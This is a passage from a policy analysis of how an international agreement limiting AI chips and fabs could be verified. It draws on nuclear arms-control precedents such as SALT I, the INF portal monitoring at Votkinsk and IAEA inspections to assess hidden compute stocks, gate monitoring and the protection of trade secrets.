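Before an agreement takes effect, a government could set aside chips for a secret AI program. Plan A estimates that if China began a year in advance and the United States enforced its rules competently, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent confidence interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. Out of a world stock of 54 million H100-equivalents, that is 54,000 to 750,000.

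Recent smuggling suggests that the lower end is optimistic. Smugglers took 480,000 H100-equivalents to China in 2025, or 2.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of that year. Prosecutors and journalists had traced a good part of this, so not all of it would count as hidden. But if Epoch AI's central estimate is right, some 380,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.9 percent of the stock, reached China by the end of 2025 without any public allegation. Those chips are scattered among many companies, and a government might struggle to gather them into one program without attracting attention. One percent therefore seems realistic with enforcement like that of 2025, while 0.1 percent would need enforcement many times better. Chips from China's own fabs could add to the total.

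Even the lower end, 54,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough to break a strict agreement. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a program with that many could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in 13 hours. It could match the training of Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model that took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in about nine months. A program with 750,000 could do that in under three weeks, and would have more computing power than xAI did at the end of 2025.

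These figures partly support the Plan A team's objection to dismantling the chip supply chain. If the legal stock kept growing while the hidden program received no new chips, the share of the world's total held in 750,000 hidden H100-equivalents would fall from 1.4 percent to less than 0.2 percent by 2031 on the slow-growth path. Under a halt, the hidden share would stay about the same until the chips wore out. A halt would therefore favor a secret cheater, and governments would have to weigh that against Davidson's dry tinder argument.

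### Better algorithms on the same chips

AI capabilities can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains little of this, since chips become only about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Most of the fall must come from better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins, but we can't tell from prices alone how much each contributed. The prices are also for using finished models, so they are weak evidence about the cost of training new ones.

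For training, suppose that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, which is much slower than even the smallest fall in prices. After five years, developers would need 1/243 as much. The 34 million H100-equivalents left at the end of 2031 after a halt could then do the work of about 8 billion running today's algorithms, or roughly 150 times what the whole stock can do now.

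A halt alone would slow AI greatly but not stop it, because algorithms would still improve. Without a halt, developers would have those better algorithms and a stock of chips 13 times larger on the slow-growth path, or 160 times larger on the fast one.

A production cap would probably slow progress in algorithms too. Researchers test new ideas by training many models, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. If a chip shortage reduced the yearly gain from better algorithms from threefold to twofold, the gain over five years would be 32-fold instead of 243-fold. AI systems that do more of the research could counteract this slowdown by choosing experiments better.

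Better algorithms would also undermine the search for hidden chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in 2031. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the most the MIRI draft lets owners keep unmonitored, could then train it in about a week. Neither a production cap nor a chip register could prevent that. Davidson's alternative, which would freeze hardware and let software improve, would therefore keep progress slow only if finding better algorithms depends heavily on large experiments, and researchers disagree about how much it does.

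## Whether outside observation is enough without inspections

If a state refused inspections, its rivals would have to rely on satellites, trade records and spies. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a nuclear arms limit without inspections in 1972. The limit held down the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but the number of warheads nearly doubled in less than nine years.

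### The missile freeze of 1972

The Interim Agreement came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Soviet side rejected inspections for fear of espionage (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The negotiators therefore limited something each side could count from space. For land-based intercontinental missiles, this was the launcher, usually a concrete silo, which is large and never moves.

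The treaty text, in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), has these main terms:

- **New launchers:** neither side would start building fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972, though each could finish those already under construction.
- **Existing launchers:** neither side would convert launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones, or enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent.
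- **Submarines:** each side could add launchers at sea up to a ceiling, if it dismantled older launchers in exchange.
- **Verification:** each side would use its own national technical means, leave the other's alone, and not deliberately hide anything from them.

The freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with an estimated 1,618, according to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The ceilings at sea were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the smaller numbers when it led in warheads and long-range bombers.

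The limit on launchers held. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses Soviet archives to show that the Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based launchers, not counting the oldest types, from 1976 on. American intelligence knew the numbers well.

Negotiators of a fab cap would face some of the same difficulties as the American and Soviet negotiators who limited missiles. The Soviet Union went from around 1,000 intercontinental missiles to around 1,500 during the talks, and governments would have a similar reason to start new fabs before a freeze. The two sides never agreed on what made a missile "heavy", and the definition of "leading-edge" could be just as contentious. They also left mobile missiles out of the agreement. The United States had wanted to ban these because they would be hard to verify, but it dropped the demand to get the agreement signed.

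### Warheads per missile and computing power per wafer

The agreement did not limit warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out that both sides could therefore put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. US Defense Department figures reproduced by FAS show what happened to the totals, which include warheads on submarines and bombers:

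| Strategic warheads | Mid-1972 | September 1977 | January 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,700 | 8,400 | 9,000 |
| Soviet Union | 2,500 | 3,300 | 7,000 |

The agreement was due to expire in October 1977, so the middle column shows the position at the end of its term. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, consider the department's figures too low for both countries. The largest Soviet increase came after 1977, but it used launchers that the freeze had allowed. By 1979, according to Podvig, almost 500 Soviet missiles carried multiple warheads, with more than 3,000 warheads in total.

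Computing power per wafer would play the same role under a fab cap. If it rose by 30 percent a year, the same number of AI wafers would provide 3.7 times as much computing power after five years. If chipmakers also raised AI's share of leading-edge wafers from 20 to 50 percent, the total would be more than nine times as high. That shift has no close parallel with missiles, because the silos already held nuclear missiles, whereas most leading-edge wafers still go into phones and other products.

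Governments could measure growth in chip performance more easily than they could count the warheads inside a missile. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests monitoring the performance of new chips by examining their designs or taking finished chips apart. An agreement could then lower the wafer limit as chips improved, at least for chips that outsiders could obtain.

Podvig's history also shows that an accurate count can mislead when nobody knows what the counted objects can do. In the late 1970s, American intelligence estimated the typical miss distance of improved Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 meters, but Soviet tests showed 350 to 400 meters. The error made American silos seem far more vulnerable than they were. American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with an ability to destroy them that it barely reached a decade later, in 1991. By then, fear of a "window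 of vulnerability" had helped to justify new American missiles and a missile defense program.

Governments would be prone to the same mistake when estimating a fab's output. If satellite images are consistent with anything from 9,000 to 72,000 wafer starts a month, a cautious government will prepare for something near the top of the range, and might leave the agreement because of chips that its rival never made.

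### Reactors, centrifuge plants and fabs

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and outsiders have found plutonium production much easier to watch. A reactor makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A 25-megawatt reactor that runs for 300 days makes about 7 kilograms, slightly less than the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts as enough for a weapon. The reactor must release this heat, so observers can look for steam from a cooling tower or warm water in a river. From these signs, they can tell when the reactor is running and estimate how much plutonium it has made.

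This works only once the reactor runs. Syria disguised the building around a reactor it was constructing, and Israel bombed the site in 2007, before the reactor had started up. The IAEA concluded only several years later that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

Centrifuge plants enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of thin cylinders. They use little power, give off little heat and fit into an ordinary industrial hall or a tunnel. Three of them stayed out of public view until someone pointed them out:

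- **Natanz, Iran:** an Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, when large underground halls were already under construction.
- **Fordow, Iran:** the United States, Britain and France exposed this plant inside a mountain in September 2009, years after work had begun.
- **Yongbyon, North Korea:** in November 2010, officials showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. It was in an existing building at a nuclear site that foreign satellites had watched for decades. International inspectors had left in April 2009.

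A leading-edge fab, like a nuclear reactor, is hard to hide, but its output is difficult to identify from outside. A fab can switch from phone processors to AI processors without a visible change in the heat it gives off. Similarly, operators of a centrifuge plant can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make weapons material, and the plant's heat doesn't reveal that change either.

A limit on the number of fabs is therefore easier to check from outside, like a limit on reactors, than a limit on what the fabs make, which is more like a limit on centrifuges. The Yongbyon centrifuge hall is the most worrying precedent because the North Koreans put new machines into an old building. A state could do the same with a fab that already had a cleanroom.

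Once found, a data center is more like a reactor, because analysts can roughly estimate its computing power from its heat. But Scher and colleagues think measuring power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter would give only clues about what the chips were doing. For reasonable assurance, they would add some combination of tamper-proof cameras, hardware features in the chips and on-site inspectors.

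Outside observation works best when no production is allowed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists shutting down particular fabs as something governments could verify with satellite images and electricity monitoring. A fab without power makes no chips, and its cooling towers stop. Owners would probably want to keep the air handling on to protect the cleanroom, which would make the evidence less clear. The method fails altogether if the fab is allowed to keep making chips for cars or phones.

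### The American post at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem at a missile factory in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from June 1988, banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. The plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. Satellite photographs of the railcars could not show which missile was inside.

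The solution was to station inspectors at the gate, as FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant and watch its exits around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened.

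For the other missiles, inspectors used CargoScan, an X-ray system that measured the second stage through the canister. This stage was 2.87 meters long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25, so inspectors could rely mainly on the 20-centimeter difference and did not need to learn how the missile worked.

The Soviet Union had the same rights at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. According to FAS, the US government offered to build the Soviet inspectors a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court.

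Permanent monitoring took a long time to work as planned. The Americans arrived in July 1988, but their X-ray system, CargoScan, was ready only in January 1990, and Soviet officials then objected to its safety procedures and the storage of its data tapes. FAS recounts that in March 1990, three missiles left the plant without an X-ray. The Americans checked two of the railcars by hand and had the canister in the third opened. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both sides spent five days at the plant, and CargoScan was running by the end of the month. The parties to an agreement on fabs would need to settle such details before its limits took effect, or accept a year or two of incomplete checks.

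### How monitors could watch a fab's gates

A similar post outside a fab could check the machines and blank wafers that go in and the finished wafers that come out. Machines are the easiest to check, because a lithography system that arrives in 40 containers would be hard to get past a guarded gate unnoticed. Counting the blank wafers would show roughly how many the fab starts processing.

Finished wafers are harder to check than missiles because they are much smaller. At Magna, according to FAS, inspectors could ignore most cargo under 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. A wafer is 30 centimeters across, and fabs carry them in boxes of 25. If each wafer holds 60 AI processors and 65 percent of them work, a box contains about 975 working processors. One unchecked box a day would carry more than 350,000 working processors a year.

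The number of boxes is manageable, though. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month ships about 1,000 a day, which fill about 40 boxes. All the boxes would have to leave through a few guarded exits, and monitors would have to search people and vehicles at the other exits.

They could then photograph a random sample of wafers in a clean chamber. Large AI processors form a coarse grid of about 60 on each wafer, compared with several hundred phone processors, so a low-resolution picture would show the difference without revealing the circuits. Suppose a fab has declared only phone chips, and monitors check 30 wafers a day:

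- If a tenth of the wafers secretly carry AI processors, the chance of missing all of them on a given day is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent.
- If one in a hundred does, the chance is 0.99^30, or 74 percent on a given day, but it falls to about 5 percent after ten days.

A chip designer could get around this by splitting an AI processor into smaller pieces that look like phone chips on the wafer and joining them later. Monitors would therefore need to be at packaging plants too, where they could recognize AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory.

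Gate monitoring would also be expensive. Staffing 40 sites at the level of Votkinsk would take 1,200 monitors at any one time. Baker notes that the New START treaty of 2010 dropped gate monitoring, reportedly because it had been expensive and not very useful. Gate monitoring would be more useful at fabs, because their output changes all the time and a visitor could easily miss a violation that lasted a few weeks.

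### What Baker concludes from nuclear verification

Baker reviewed the record of three kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop countries from acquiring weapons, those that limit American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban tests. For each kind, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. The systems for the first two kinds combine declarations, inspections and national intelligence. Test bans rely mainly on distant sensors, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release telltale particles, but making an AI chip produces no such signal.

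The IAEA's original inspections covered only the sites that a country had declared, and they missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its program in buildings next to declared sites, and nobody outside knew how close it had come to a bomb until after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained the right to visit nearly any location at short notice in countries that agreed to it. An agreement on fabs would need a similar right of access because neighboring fabs can be linked, as SMIC's two are.

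Baker's account also explains why intelligence agencies and inspectors need each other. The IAEA finds most suspect sites through tips from intelligence agencies, which see far more than it does. But a government can't easily persuade others with evidence it refuses to show, as American officials discovered when they accused ASML. Inspectors can visit the site and report what they find. In principle, the IAEA doesn't need proof of a violation, because it can report a country whose compliance it can't verify. If a fab agreement had the same rule, a country that refused a visit would risk being reported.

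Baker's cautious optimism about AI agreements depends on chips with built-in monitoring and on inspectors who can confirm that nobody has tampered with them, so it gives little support to the idea that satellites would be enough. The nuclear record is also less reassuring than "no known major failure" suggests, because few countries have tried to cheat the strongest verification systems, and any successful cheating might still be secret.

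### Steps between satellites and permanent monitors

A government that rejects permanent monitors might still accept something less. The steps below run from the least to the most intrusive:

| Step | Unknown that it removes | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| List of declared fabs | What each large building is supposed to make | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Notice of machine shipments | Which fab each new machine is meant for | Undeclared machines, software upgrades |
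| Ban on concealment | Whether a covered or disguised site has an innocent explanation | Anything that normally happens indoors |
| Toolmaker reports to all parties | How many machines exist, where they are and how fast they run | Which chips they print, machines from unknown makers |
| Visits | Which machines and process a fab has | What it makes between visits |
| Permanent monitors at the gates | Wafer starts, and the number and type of chips that leave | Output of undeclared fabs |

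Declarations are useful even if some are false, because a detailed lie is easier to expose than a vague one. Baker cites Syria, which bought large quantities of the mineral barite and said it was for shielding hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel destroyed its reactor building. Similarly, analysts could compare a fab's declared output with its purchases of wafers and photoresist.

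Notice of shipments would work better if the buyer also had to show the machines. Some nuclear treaties require countries to display certain weapons to satellites, for example by opening the roof of a shelter. A chipmaker could likewise leave the numbered containers of a lithography machine outside for a day before installing the machine.

**A ban on concealment** would impose little burden. SALT I included one in 1972, but it exempted existing construction and assembly practices. Fabs already install their machines indoors, so a ban with the same exemption would reveal nothing about those machines. It would mainly stop a state from roofing over a construction site or disguising a gas plant.

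Reports from toolmakers would give every party, including China, the records that only ASML and its customers see today. They would also need to cover Chinese toolmakers, or the United States would have no reason to agree.

Visits work better for checking machines than products. The IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice. Nobody could remove a 180-ton lithography machine in that time, but a fab could take the forbidden masks out of its machines and hide the wafers. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add cameras, employee interviews and audits of the fab's inventory. They would have inspectors check that the fab has the capacity its owner claims and makes nothing unauthorized.

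The checks governments would need depend on what they want to limit. For a cap on new fabs, declarations and a ban on concealment would add useful detail to satellite images, and occasional visits could settle doubtful cases. A cap on chipmaking tools needs toolmakers' reports and visits. A cap on wafer starts or AI chips needs permanent monitors or something equally intrusive.

### Trade secrets

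Chipmakers would object to visits and permanent monitors because their methods are worth billions of dollars and took decades to develop. TSMC also holds the designs of customers who compete with each other. Inspections would be riskier than at Votkinsk because Chinese inspectors in a Taiwanese fab might learn how to make the chips that the agreement restricts.

Gate monitoring avoids much of this objection because the monitors stay outside. Nuclear inspectors have also worked close to secrets without seeing them. Under New START, the inspected side put soft covers over a missile's warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. The IAEA has cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs. In a 1998 report cited by Baker, the IAEA found no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970, though it was judging its own record.

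Some commercial information would still get out. A monitor who counted wafers by type could work out how much of a fab's capacity went to AI chips, which investors and competitors would pay to know. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), recommends neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-protecting ways to share data. The study covers how to check whether a chip was tampered with during design or manufacture, and it concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most harm.

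The same approach could help with counting. A fab could give a neutral verifier an encrypted production log every day. The verifier would pick a few entries at random, have the fab decrypt them, and compare them with the wafers at the gate. Only the total would go to other governments. The IAEA uses a similar method at some nuclear plants, where operators declare the material they receive and hold it for a set time in case an inspector arrives.

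None of this would protect a fab's secrets from an expert inspector inside, who could learn a lot from the choice and arrangement of machines. The countries with the most to lose would probably resist inspections the most. In the nuclear negotiations, major uranium producers opposed inspections of mining, and Japan wanted especially strict confidentiality rules. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have similar reasons to resist inspections of fabs and toolmakers.

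The countries with nuclear weapons eased such worries by offering their own civilian plants for inspection, although the treaty did not require it. The United States could likewise open a fab on its territory to inspection and test gate monitoring there before asking others to accept it. Early trials would matter because trust in inspections has grown slowly in the past. Sixteen years passed between when the Soviet Union refused inspectors in SALT I and when American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk.
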